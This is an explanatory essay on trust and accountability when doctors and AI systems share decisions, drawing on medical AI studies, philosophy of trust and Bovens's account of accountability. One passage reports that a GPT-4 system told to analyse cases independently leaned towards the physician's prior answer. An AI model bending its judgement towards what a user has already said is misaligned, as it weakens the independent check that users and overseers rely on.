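# Trust in Algorithms and Accountability When People and AI Decide Together

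## The ways people and AI share a decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems take part in many decisions that people used to make alone, such as whether a patient has cancer, which shares to buy, or whether a comment should stay on a website. Some of these systems are narrow programs that learn from past cases to sort new ones. Others are large language models, which produce text in response to text and can discuss almost any subject. A few systems decide by themselves, but more often a person takes part too and may act on output that nobody has checked. This raises questions about trust (roughly, depending on something without checking it) and accountability (roughly, who must explain and justify the decision to somebody who can impose consequences). Neither question has a single answer for AI in general, because people and AI systems divide the work of deciding in different ways.

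### Five arrangements

Much of the evidence comes from medicine, so this section uses a medical example. A lifelong smoker has a cough and is losing weight, and his doctor orders a chest X-ray. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, mention that this kind of patient may still need a CT scan, which gives a more detailed image, after a "normal" X-ray because of his history. An AI system can be used in his case in at least five ways, which differ in who produces what and in which order.

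Under *full automation* the system produces the diagnosis, which takes effect without a doctor judging the case. Such systems exist for narrow questions. One is IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, with no physician reviewing the image at the point of care. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in April 2018, and according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* it was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. In trials with 900 patients, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. However, it only identifies patients who should see a specialist, and its manufacturer has taken the unusual step of accepting contractual liability.

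In *advisory use*, the system gives one finished recommendation and a person accepts or rejects it. The software marks the smoker's film as normal or suspicious, and the doctor, who has seen both the film and the man, decides. She may see the recommendation along with the film, or only after committing to her own judgement. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (Gomez et al., 2025) calls the first arrangement AI-first assistance and the second AI-follow assistance. The AI-follow order leaves a record of what the doctor thought before the machine influenced her, and researchers often use this order to measure how much people rely on advice.

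In *monitoring with a power to intervene*, the system acts unless somebody stops it. The software would report on the smoker's film and decide whether to book the CT scan, while a doctor checked a list of such actions for mistakes. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes an acne app on trial in Utah that moves from advisory use to monitoring as the pilot grows. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the software sends prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of them once a month. A reviewer who finds a mistake after a prescription has gone out can only repair its effects and protect later patients. This may not matter much for creams whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling,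 but it would for a missed tumour.

Under a *division of cases*, person and machine work on different patients. Nash and colleagues discuss a scheme in which software reports the chest X-rays it classes as normal and radiologists report the rest, which amounts to full automation for the films the software reports. The outcome depends on how the films are divided. In studies that Nash and colleagues cite, developers set the software so cautiously that it caught more than 99% of abnormal films, but it cleared only 28% to 67% of the normal ones and left the others to radiologists. The software could well be the one to report the smoker's film, and nobody would connect the film with his cough. British radiation rules currently forbid the scheme because a human operator must sign every report.

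Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested a scheme in which people decide in advance which kinds of cases the model should handle. Participants studied how a model behaved on online comments, then wrote keyword rules to mark the comments on which it could be relied upon to act. With rules written by 240 online workers, a larger share of the comments the model flagged were toxic than when it worked alone. When the model had been trained on a different kind of data, the rules still helped, but it did no better than simple keyword filtering.

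The last way is the *joint decision*, in which a person and an AI system each contribute to the reasoning and at least one builds on the other's contribution before the decision is final. The doctor writes that she suspects lung cancer and gives her reasons. The system replies with a list of possible diagnoses, ranks tuberculosis second, and points to a blood result that doesn't fit cancer well. She asks how to tell the two apart and orders a test she had not thought of at the start. By then it may be hard to say which parts of the diagnosis are hers.

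*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested shared diagnosis with 70 US physicians, using written cases based on real patients. The researchers configured the language model GPT-4 to form its own diagnosis, compare it with the physician's, write a synthesis that marked agreement and disagreement, and invite discussion. One group of 27 could use the AI from the outset. The other 43 first answered with ordinary reference works, then consulted the AI. Graders scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. Physicians averaged 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they consulted the AI second, and 85% when they had it from the outset. The AI alone scored higher (87% in the paper's results, 90% in its abstract), but the difference was not significant. Working with the AI improved the physicians' performance on these written cases, but the physicians and AI together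 did no better than the AI alone.

The transcripts also show how easily the way people and AI share a decision can change. Of the 43 physicians who consulted the AI second, 14 typed only the required input, yet all 14 changed their answers, which looks more like taking advice than like discussion. The AI was instructed to produce an independent analysis before using the physician's answer, but Everett and colleagues found signs that its analysis leaned towards what the physician had already written.

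### Person and algorithm as a small organisation

Researchers in organisation design, a branch of management studies, have terms for describing all five arrangements. They treat the doctor and the AI system as a very small organisation whose product is a decision. Whoever sets it up has to divide the labour by breaking the decision into tasks and assigning each one to a member. They then have to integrate the parts by settling what information and feedback each member receives and who deals with exceptions. Tasks can run in sequence, with one member's output feeding into the next task, or in parallel, with both outputs entering the result directly. The members can do the same task or different ones.

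Giving people and AI different tasks makes sense where one is plainly better at something. For example, software can measure a shadow on an X-ray while the doctor finds out whether the patient would agree to surgery. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a news item from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a proposal to divide radiology work in this way. In one version, the AI prepares the clinical background from health records before the radiologist interprets the image. In another, the radiologist begins and the AI drafts the report. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the proposal, describes radiologists today as "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it", and thinks clear roles would end this.

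Giving both members the same task looks wasteful, but decisions differ from most physical products in that two attempts can cancel each other's errors. Suppose that the doctor and the system each estimate some quantity, say the size of a tumour, with errors that average zero, have the same variance σ² and have correlation ρ. The mean of their two estimates then has an error variance of

σ²(1 + ρ) / 2.

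If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the variance of the average is half that of either estimate alone. If the errors always coincide (ρ = 1), averaging does not reduce the variance. An AI system that has read the doctor's answer before giving its own probably has a higher ρ, so its agreement with her is weaker evidence than it appears. But in a discussion the doctor may also mention a fact that the system lacked, which averaging cannot supply. Which effect is larger will vary by task and cannot be determined from the formula.

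The design also affects what the members can learn. A doctor who hears only that the joint diagnosis was wrong cannot tell whether her step or the system's was at fault, and may correct the wrong one. A member late in a sequence sees only the cases that earlier members pass on. For this reason, Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who stop seeing normal films would gradually lose their sense of what normal looks like.

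Jain, Garg and Khera (2022), in *Effective human–AI work design for collaborative decision-making*, asked people how they would feel about working in several such configurations. People did not trust an AI colleague less than a human one in any of them, and Jain and colleagues suggest that distrust of AI may have less to do with the machine than with how the work is divided. Answers about imagined situations are weak evidence of what people do at work. If the suggestion is right, though, whether doctors trust AI depends partly on how they share the work with it.

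### What makes a decision high-stakes

A decision is high-stakes to the extent that an error could do severe harm, that the harm would be hard to reverse, and that it would fall on people who did not choose the system. The stakes don't depend on how often the system errs, so even a very accurate system can take part in high-stakes decisions.

*Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) gives a useful benchmark for severity by defining safety-critical industries as those where failure may mean loss of life, serious injury, serious environmental damage, or harm to plant or property. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also rates tasks on impact, as well as on whether anyone can undo the result and whether it stays private or reaches outsiders. Reaching outsiders is close to affecting people who did not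 choose the system, but some outsiders may have agreed to its use, such as a client whose lawyer drafts a contract with AI. A patient brought unconscious into an emergency department has had no chance to agree.

A decision can have some of these features without the others. The Utah acne patients chose their app, and most of the likely harm is mild. Someone whose comment is removed from a website did not choose the filter, but Lai and colleagues treat single moderation decisions as relatively low-stakes because each has such minor consequences. The smoker's diagnosis has all three features, because a missed cancer can kill him, a later scan cannot restore the lost months, and he had no say in which software his hospital bought. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

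### From single recommendations to long exchanges

Research on how people and AI share decisions has mostly studied cases where the AI gives a single recommendation. Gomez and colleagues reviewed 105 studies from 2013 to June 2023 and counted 131 sequences of interaction. The AI's answer came first in 67 and followed the person's own in 28. Only six involved a guided dialogue, and nine allowed one side to delegate the decision to the other. Clinical trials may still follow a similar pattern. In *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials*, Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026) sorted 15 registered trials with the help of two human reviewers and six language models. They placed 13 in the pattern where the AI produces an output and a human then decides. They chose the trials for variety, so this proportion does not estimate how common the pattern is. They also found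 that trial records often leave unclear who acts first and who oversees whom.

Shao and colleagues analysed 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer AI chatbot. They classed 44% of the tasks as "consequential" and another 12% as "high-stakes". Conversations about throwaway tasks averaged 6.5 turns, compared with 12.4 for high-stakes tasks. In 72% of conversations, the human led and the AI assisted. Users mostly reworked the AI's output, and the share who used it word for word fell from 21% on the lowest-stakes tasks to 13% on the highest-stakes ones.

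Reworking, however, drops from 60% of consequential conversations to 52% of high-stakes ones, while requests for explanation rise to 21%. Shao and colleagues interpret this in one place as close scrutiny before people rely on the output and in another as a possible weakening of oversight, and their data do not show which interpretation is correct. A language model assigned all the labels, and the researchers checked its labels against their own on only ten conversations for each labelling scheme, so small differences between tiers deserve little weight.

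AI agents go further by operating other software to carry out tasks. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) tested interfaces that combine ordinary menus with an agent. Participants told to rely on the agent as much as possible still used it rarely and unevenly. But they clicked and navigated less than any other group, because one successful request replaced a chain of locating, opening and acting. A doctor who asks an agent to go through the smoker's records and arrange suitable follow-up similarly makes one request instead of a dozen small choices, each of which she would once have seen herself.

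### The thesis in three claims

Different writers have said, mostly separately, that working jointly with AI takes trust, that someone must remain answerable, and that good design can secure both. Put together, their remarks yield a thesis with three claims:

1. Joint decisions require more trust in the algorithm than other uses of AI do.
2. This trust must not erode accountability for the decision.
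3. Trust and accountability can go together, even where errors are costly.

This version of the thesis is a reconstruction, and some of its claims could be true while others are false. The first is that joint decisions need *more* trust than full automation, which is not obvious, since under full automation the doctor checks nothing at all. The second, that trust must leave accountability intact, is a norm that someone could accept while rejecting the first claim. The third is that this trust and accountability are compatible, which depends on how people behave and what institutions can arrange. If they are incompatible and the other two claims hold, the doctor should not reason jointly with the system about the smoker's cancer, however good its suggestions are.

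## What it is to trust an algorithm

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what trust is, and whether joint decisions require more of it than other uses of AI depends on the answer. Suppose the X-ray software marks the smoker's film as normal and his doctor sends him home. On some accounts she has trusted the software, while on others she has merely relied on it, because nobody can trust a machine. Public discussion of trustworthy AI rarely settles this question. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) criticises the demand that AI systems be "demonstrably worthy of trust" because it comes with no analysis of what trusting one would involve.

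Most accounts at least share the form "someone trusts something to do something". The doctor may trust the software to find a large tumour but not to tell cancer from tuberculosis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* calls this three-place trust and notes that most philosophers treat it as basic, although Paul Faulkner objects that an infant trusts its mother with no particular task in mind. The three-place form fits software well enough, because people use software for particular jobs. The one who trusts may also be someone or something other than the direct user. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) distinguishes the programmer who uses an AI agent's code, the organisation that depends on the result, and another AI agent that takes the code as input. The smoker, his doctor and the hospital all depend on the X-ray software,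 and they may trust it to different degrees or not at all.

### Three accounts of trust

Annette Baier, whose 1986 work began the modern philosophical discussion, separated trust from reliance. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* illustrates the difference with a teacher who uses a colleague's daily walk past the door at five to noon as the signal to leave for class. If the colleague doesn't pass one day, the teacher may be disappointed but has no complaint, whereas the teacher could feel betrayed if the colleague had promised to knock and didn't. Baier explained the difference by saying that a person who trusts counts on the other's goodwill. Karen Jones later described trust as optimism about someone's goodwill and competence.

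Trust may not require goodwill. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient can trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting any goodwill from her. Katherine Hawley based trust on commitment instead. On her account, to trust people to do something is to believe they have committed themselves to it and to rely on them to keep that commitment. Whether trust rests on goodwill or commitment, whatever is trusted must be able to want something or commit to something. X-ray software has no goodwill toward the smoker and has made no commitment to his doctor, so on either account she cannot trust it, however accurate it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jones as saying, "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Her examples of agents that are not people were firms and government bodies, and her remark leaves open whether a language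 model that discusses a diagnosis could qualify.

Psychologists and management researchers start instead from the risk a person takes in trusting. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model, to trust is to accept vulnerability to what another party does because of positive expectations about it. Lee and See define trust in automation similarly. *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reads Lee and See's definition as having three elements: the person is vulnerable, she expects the system to serve her goal, and her trust is an attitude rather than a behaviour. These definitions don't require the trusted party to have a will, so the doctor can trust the software.

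*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) adapts this approach to AI. It begins with trust between people, in which one person expects another to look after her interests and knowingly accepts that the other's actions could harm her. For an AI system, looking after someone's interests means only avoiding outcomes that are bad for that person. A loan officer who uses a credit score, for example, is vulnerable to the applicant's default. Jacovi and colleagues add that the trusting person must see the outcome as both undesirable and possible. Oddly, this implies that a doctor who believed the software could never miss a tumour would not be trusting it, since she would see no risk to accept.

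Vereschak and colleagues also asked people what they meant by trust in AI. They interviewed seven people who develop or manage AI products and seven who had been subject to AI-assisted decisions about jobs, loans or access to services. The interviewees named positive expectations and perceived risk, as the definitions do. Several added that the task must be complex, meaning that a person cannot easily judge whether the recommendation is good. The sample is tiny and was recruited partly through friends and colleagues, so the interviews show only that some people use the word in this way. But the complexity condition makes sense, because if the doctor could see at a glance that the film was normal, she would hardly need to trust the algorithm.

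On Nguyen's own account, to trust something to do a job is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will. This attitude combines a disposition to accept immediately that the thing will do the job with a disposition to deflect questions about that acceptance. A novice climber who hangs from a rope while telling herself that it will hold relies on the rope but does not yet trust it. An experienced climber focuses on the rock without thinking about the rope. Some climbers train for this by repeatedly jumping off the wall until being caught becomes boring.

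Such trust can rest on good reasons. A hospital might test X-ray software for a year before its doctors stop questioning the results, and only then would they trust it. Trust also comes in degrees and can be lost, although reopening a settled question takes stronger evidence than swaying someone who is still deliberating. A person can also have general doubts about something and still trust it. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher who studies how fallible memory is but never questions her own recollection of breakfast. A doctor could likewise lecture on the failure rates of diagnostic software and still act on each result without questioning it.

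Nguyen thinks people need this attitude because nobody has the attention to question everything. It lets them build outside resources into their own thinking, almost as they use their own memory. But errors enter their thinking the same way, which is a problem for anyone who must later give reasons for a decision. Drawing on Wittgenstein, Coliva (2025) argues in *Hinge trust* that a more basic stance of trust comes before the ability to form justified beliefs at all, and that we trust things and our own senses in this way, as well as people.

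### Can a machine betray anyone?

The case against trust in machines turns on betrayal. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Failed trust makes a feeling of betrayal appropriate, whereas failed reliance calls only for disappointment.
2. Only an agent with motives or commitments can betray anyone.
3. A machine is not such an agent.
4. So people can rely on machines but cannot trust them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and ordinary cases support it. In Hawley's example, a shelf gives way under a vase, and it would be out of place to feel betrayed by the shelf.

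Nguyen rejects the premise that only agents can betray us. People say that their memory or their shaking hands have betrayed them, and earthquake survivors have said the same of the ground. He explains this by integration, meaning that a person has made something a working part of how she thinks or moves. When it fails, she is alienated from it, and her reaction is appropriate because a part has failed the whole. This would explain why we are only annoyed when a bookshelf collapses but react more sharply when a car's steering suddenly fails. It would also explain why broken commitments often don't feel like betrayal. For example, people usually respond with anger when payroll staff neglect their duties.

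A defender of the argument can reply that talk of betrayal by the ground is a metaphor. Nguyen disagrees, and adds that even a metaphor would need explaining, since people use this one in particular. He grants that objects are not open to moral criticism, and he presents his account as describing one form of trust alongside trust in agents. That limited claim seems right. If betrayal means a moral wrong, machines cannot commit it, but then the premise that trust always carries the possibility of betrayal assumes that all trust is a moral relation. Someone who thinks that people trust ropes has no reason to accept that assumption.

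Betrayal may be too strong a test of trust. A teacher who trusts a student to come to a meeting feels let down when he forgets, but hardly betrayed. Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, looks at anger and frustration instead. If a writer's trust in a word processor were only a prediction that it would probably save her document, losing the file would give her reason to revise her estimate, and perhaps to be puzzled, but not to be angry at the program, because an unlikely event does not contradict a judgement of likelihood. Nickel infers from her anger that she also believed she was entitled to have the program save the file. In the same way, people feel entitled to have a vending machine register their coin, but not to have a tossed coin land heads because they bet on it. On his account, to trust an artefact is to be willing to rely on it for something one values, while holding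 that relying on it is worthwhile and that one is entitled to the performance. Nickel claims at this stage only that people have this attitude, not that anger at a computer is reasonable.

In *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, Tallant (2019) also appeals to what people do. He argues that some people really do trust a ladder to hold their weight, which is a problem for any theory that reserves trust for agents. He also thinks they shouldn't trust it. His position separates whether people trust objects from whether they are right to, two questions that the argument from betrayal conflates.

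There is also a practical reason to allow that people can trust machines. If trust in software were a category mistake, distrust of it would be one too. Someone could then tell a doctor who said she distrusted the X-ray software that she was misusing the word and could only decline to rely on it. But people who distrust a tool demand that somebody put things right, which they don't do merely by deciding not to use it. Critics worry instead that talk of trust leads people to credit software with goodwill and to overlook the companies responsible for it. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) reports the complaint that "trustworthy AI" is a marketing ploy. Whether talking about trust in software does more harm than avoiding such talk is an empirical question.

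One compromise is that trust in an artefact is really trust in the people behind it. On this view, someone who trusts a bridge trusts its builders and the officials who maintain it, and if the bridge fails, they have betrayed her. Nickel objects that when he turns the key in his car, he relies on the ignition to fire, and no employee of the manufacturer performs that action. We can trust someone or something to do only what we could rely on them to do, so he must be trusting the car. Nguyen gives the counterexample of an old climbing rope, whose maker's intentions matter less than how climbers have treated it since. He adds that the makers of machine-learning systems often don't understand how those systems work, so trust in the makers could not cover everything the systems do.

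These replies show that trust in a machine and trust in its makers have different objects. If the software misses the smoker's tumour, the tool has let his doctor down, and the manufacturer has also wronged her if it hid poor test results. In practice, though, the two kinds of trust seem to be linked. The developers whom Vereschak and colleagues interviewed said that users who trust the team often trust the system before it exists. Eight of the 14 interviewees thought that certification affects trust, and five of those stressed that it matters who issues the certificate.

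### Trust, reliance, compliance and confidence

To rely on an algorithm is to act on its output, whatever one's attitude to it. A person who climbs a ladder without thinking relies on it, and on Nguyen's account she also trusts it. On Jacovi and colleagues' account, she may not trust it if it has never occurred to her that the ladder could break. But she is as exposed to a fall as a climber who has weighed the danger, and her failure to consider it is part of what makes her position precarious, so it seems better to count her as trusting the ladder. The ladder's trustworthiness depends on the condition of its rungs, not on whether she trusts it.

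A doctor may distrust the X-ray software but follow its classification because a rule requires her to. This is compliance, which is reliance produced by a rule or instruction. Paaßen and colleagues note that workplace rules and welfare procedures put people in this position. One developer told Vereschak and colleagues that users may follow a recommendation simply because they have no alternative. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) also separates trust from observed reliance. A hospital that counts how often its doctors accept the software's output is therefore measuring how much they rely on it, and could wrongly conclude that resentful doctors trust the software.

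A radiologist in the opposite position would gladly send out the software's report unread, but she rereads every film because the rules require her signature. Whether she trusts the software depends on what she would do if nothing required or prevented the check. She has no doubts about the software and would stop checking, so she trusts it even though she never depends on it unchecked. In a similar way, parents who insure the car before a teenager drives it have not thereby stopped trusting the teenager. Some checking does seem to exclude trust, which Baier compared to a plant that may not survive having its roots inspected. Someone who lends a friend the car and then secretly follows it home because he has doubts does not trust the friend.

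The smoker had no say in which software the hospital bought, which raises a different difficulty. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann tied trust to risk, which he defined as possible harm from one's own decision. He used "danger" for possible harm that comes from outside, whatever one decides, and held that people facing danger can have confidence rather than trust. In his example, rain is simply a danger until umbrellas are on sale. After that, a person who leaves home without one risks getting wet. Paaßen and colleagues conclude that the hospital takes a risk when it uses AI, that its patients face a danger, and that it makes no sense to expect the patients to trust the system. This goes a little too far. A patient who knows about the software may be able to ask for a radiologist or change clinics, and that choice allows him to trust the software or refuse to. The smoker has not been told about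 the software, so at most he has confidence in the hospital.

### Warranted trust and healthy distrust

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. Two doctors might trust the same accurate software, one because she has followed its results for a year and the other because she likes its calm, well-designed screen. Only the first doctor's trust is warranted, because if an update made the software worse, her trust would fall as she saw the mistakes, while the second doctor would keep trusting it as long as the screen stayed the same.

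Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two causes of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from a system's observable reasoning, as when a doctor sees that the software has flagged a shadow for reasons she recognises as sound. Extrinsic trust comes from its external behaviour, such as its record on past films. They also insist that trust is always trust in a *contract*, meaning something specific the system is supposed to do, and that people should state which one. A model might be right on 80% of one half of the films and 20% of the other half, which makes it right half the time overall, no better than tossing a coin. If an explanation reveals which films belong to which half, a doctor can reasonably trust the model on the films it handles well. She is trusting that she can tell where it will be right, which she could not have learned from its average accuracy.

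A system can meet its specifications and still give people reason to distrust it. Paaßen and colleagues describe a health insurer that scores people's risk of future illness to set their premiums. Even if independent agencies have certified the scoring system, a customer has reason to distrust its use, because the insurer gains from overestimating the risk. Paaßen and colleagues call this stance healthy distrust, by which they mean a partly rational, partly emotional wariness towards a particular use of AI in a particular social setting. Such distrust can be appropriate and even desirable. It is more than a lack of trust, since someone who has never heard of the scoring system neither trusts nor distrusts it. A person can also trust and distrust the same system, as when a doctor trusts software on the kind of film it learned from and distrusts it on anything unusual.

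Some psychological evidence suggests that distrust has benefits. Paaßen and colleagues cite experiments by Yaacov Schul and others in which people in a distrustful frame of mind outperformed trusting people in unusual environments, where routine strategies work less well. According to other research, distrust also leads people to reject correct information. These studies mostly concern deception between people, and Paaßen and colleagues doubt that habits evolved for catching liars will help much with software, which usually has no intention to deceive.

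Part of the value of healthy distrust seems to come from being right. If trustworthiness includes the conduct of those who run a system, as it should, then the insurer's incentives already make its scoring less trustworthy, and the customer's distrust is well founded. A stronger reason to value distrust applies even to good systems run by honest people. Paaßen and colleagues point out that a person who oversees an AI system must at least anticipate that it could fail, or she will never step in, so her wariness is useful before anyone knows whether the system deserves it.

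Not everyone is able to practise healthy distrust, however. It has to be based on something the person does trust, such as a doctor's own experience of reading films, and the smoker has no such basis. Even a doctor with that experience may be unable to act on her distrust if the rules require her to follow the software. Paaßen and colleagues accept that healthy distrust will sometimes delay the use of systems that would have helped, but think the delay is worthwhile given the record of discrimination and surveillance. That judgement is harder to accept for a diagnostic tool that finds tumours doctors miss.

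### A working definition

From here on, *trust* means willingness to depend on something without checking it, while exposed to loss if it fails. The exposure to loss comes from the psychologists' accounts, but the person need not have noticed it, so the thoughtless climber and the doctor who believes her software infallible both count as trusting. The condition about checking is a weaker form of Nguyen's, since a doctor can be willing to go without a check while still thinking the question over. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) gives a reason to make checking central, because it treats trust as what saves people the work of monitoring and verifying. That work is also how a doctor discovers the software's mistakes and learns enough to defend the diagnosis as her own.

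The definition leaves out goodwill. Algorithms have none, so if trust required it, the claim that joint decisions require more trust in the algorithm would be false by definition, and no evidence about doctors and software could count for or against it. But trust defined only as a willingness to go without checking doesn't explain why someone who is betrayed has a claim against those who betrayed him. When software fails the smoker, any such claim must be against people or institutions, and whether he has one depends on who was accountable for the decision.

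## What it is to be accountable for a decision

According to the person who posted it online, IBM used a training slide in 1979 stating that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) describes what little is known about the slide's origin. The person who posted it found the page among their father's work documents, shared a picture of it in 2017, and lost the original in a flood two years later. IBM's archivist searched several times without finding a copy.

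The slide's conclusion follows from its premise only if whoever makes a management decision must also be the one accountable for it. If someone else could answer for the computer's decisions, as an employer often answers for an employee's, the computer's own lack of accountability might not matter. But it helps to know what the computer lacks before asking whether someone else can supply it.

In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, Trystan Goetze compares being refused a loan by a financial adviser with being refused one by a computer system. An applicant can ask the adviser for reasons, mention an overlooked fact such as being a student, and complain to the adviser's supervisor or a regulator. The computer system takes in only the kinds of information its designers provided for, may give no reasons, and is pointless to blame. Some of these limits have eased,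 since a language model like the one Everett and colleagues tested can discuss its disagreements with a physician. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports the view that an algorithm can never adequately justify its reasoning to patients or authorities, but this may prove wrong as models get better at explaining themselves. Even a model that gave excellent explanations would have no obligation to anyone to give them, and it has no licence, salary or reputation to lose. An engineer can retrain it or switch it off, but that doesn't hold anyone accountable.

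### An actor and a forum

Suppose the smoker's X-ray report was normal, and he learned five months later that he had lung cancer. Bovens (2007) wrote *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* about European officials, but his definition fits a hospital just as well. He defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor*, such as the smoker's doctor, and a *forum*, such as a medical tribunal. The actor must explain and justify her conduct, the forum can question her and pass judgement, and she may face consequences.

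Under Bovens's definition, a doctor is not being held to account if she discusses the case only because she chooses to, if she lists what she did without saying why it was reasonable, or if nobody can question her. She must also face possible consequences, but these can be informal, such as bad publicity, and need not be punishments. Bovens avoids the word "sanctions" partly because many ombudsmen secure redress for people without the power to impose sanctions. Because the consequences need only be possible, a tribunal that clears the doctor has held her to account just as much as one that takes away her licence.

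She may have to answer to several forums with different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A court would ask whether she broke the law, and a professional tribunal would ask whether she practised competently. The smoker may only want to know why nobody ordered a CT scan.

Forums face the problem of many hands when so many people contributed to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who did what. A forum judging a hospital, for example, can treat the whole hospital as a single actor, make its director answer for everyone, pick any member to answer for the group, or judge each person on their own contribution. Bovens considers the last approach the most morally adequate and notes that medical tribunals use it when they try to establish precisely how far an individual physician's performance met professional standards. This approach also requires the most knowledge of who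 did what.

### What accountability is not

Accountability is easily confused with causal responsibility and blameworthiness. Causal responsibility concerns only what brought the harm about. The software helped cause the smoker's late diagnosis, as a power cut might have, but neither owes him an explanation. Blameworthiness is one verdict a forum may reach about an actor, so a doctor can be accountable for a report without being to blame for the error in it.

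Legal liability is exposure to a penalty or a duty to pay under the law. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that moral accountability and legal liability can each exist without the other. A manufacturer that compensates the smoker under a contract but never tells him what went wrong has met a liability without giving an account. A doctor gives him an account when she explains her reasoning to him, even if she owes him nothing in law.

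Transparency supplies information that a forum can use, but for Bovens it is not enough for accountability. A hospital could publish its software's error rates every month without anyone in particular examining them.

Human oversight is the doctor's task of noticing and correcting the software's errors, and she can do it without being asked how well she did. A hospital director can also be accountable for a system that nobody oversees. Slosser, Aasa and Olsen (2023), in *Trustworthy AI*, criticise the draft of the European Union's AI Act for relying on a human in the loop as a safeguard. They point out that people wrongly override machines and also blindly follow them, often without knowing which they are doing. Accountability could still improve oversight, because people who expect to be questioned later tend to adjust their conduct beforehand, as Bovens says of officials.

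### The responsibility gap

A forum can call someone in and still find that nobody deserves to bear responsibility for what happened. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines which learn would make this common. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives in the light of them.
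2. With a learning machine, neither the makers nor the operators can predict or control its behaviour well enough to meet this condition.
3. The machine cannot bear responsibility either.
4. So for some of the harm that such machines cause, nobody is responsible.

Matthias leaves the third premise mostly implicit and defends the first with ordinary cases. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, we hold the user responsible. If the candle explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. Similarly, when a maker specifies in an operating manual how a device will behave, the maker transfers control of the device to the operator.

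Machine learning interferes with this handover. A programmer can read a conventional program line by line and correct it. A neural network stores information in numerical weights that nobody can read as a list of rules, so its makers have to infer what it has learned by testing it. Some machines also keep learning in use. Matthias describes lifts in an office tower that learn to wait at the floor where a conference is being held and have to adapt again when it ends. They learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable.

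One of Matthias's examples is close to the smoker's case. A program identifies lung cancer cells in biopsy images where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. If it wrongly tells a healthy person that he has cancer, Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer, who did the best he could. He dismisses the suggestion that an expert verify each diagnosis, because the program exists for places without experts.

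This example may also apply to a joint decision, where the expert is present. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* describes the worry that an AI system could produce a cancer diagnosis without the doctor knowing how the system reached it, or how anyone could have prevented or corrected a mistake. The doctor controls whether the diagnosis goes into the patient's record, but may not know enough to use that control well.

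### Replies to the argument

The first premise is plausible only if it doesn't require too much. *Find the Gap* points out that people routinely have gaps in knowledge and control, and that responsibility would make no sense if such gaps were enough to cancel it. A consultant cannot directly observe a junior colleague's reasoning, but she is still responsible for how she uses his opinion.

The second premise is weaker for the people who choose to use a system. They cannot predict which film the software will misread, but they can know roughly how often it misreads one. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against error and so doesn't settle who is responsible. This seems to set the bar too high. Drunk drivers don't know whom they will hit, but we hold them responsible for the risk they took. Porter, in a thesis on harm from autonomous systems, uses delegation to trace responsibility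 for unforeseen harms back to human decision-makers. Sven Nyholm similarly holds that people can be responsible for machines they supervise and direct, as they are for human subordinates. These replies identify who is responsible for choosing the system, but if that choice was reasonable, there may still be nobody to blame for the missed tumour.

Daniel Tigard doubts that anything is missing in such a case. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) reconstructs his view this way. Either we can trace the harm to people, who are then responsible, or we can't, and it is a mistake to demand a responsible party. When lightning kills a walker, nobody looks for a culprit. *Mele's Digital Zygote* questions how well the first option works in practice. Measures taken against designers afterwards have to be based on harm that really stems from the network, and repairing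 a faulty network doesn't stop developers from releasing unsafe products. The second option overlooks that a hospital chose the software, which makes it unlike lightning. Even if nobody deserves blame, the smoker can reasonably expect the hospital to explain its choice.

Peter Königs takes a milder position than Tigard. He grants that responsibility gaps may arise but denies that they should worry us much, because they arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. Manufacturers can still be blamed for carelessness, so they still have a reason to prevent harm. Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, answers that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity is. This reply is weak, because Königs could accept the definition and deny that faultless harms are gaps in that sense. Champagne also says that only autonomy resembling free will produces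 a gap and that nobody has yet built a robot with it, which would mean that X-ray software produces no gap.

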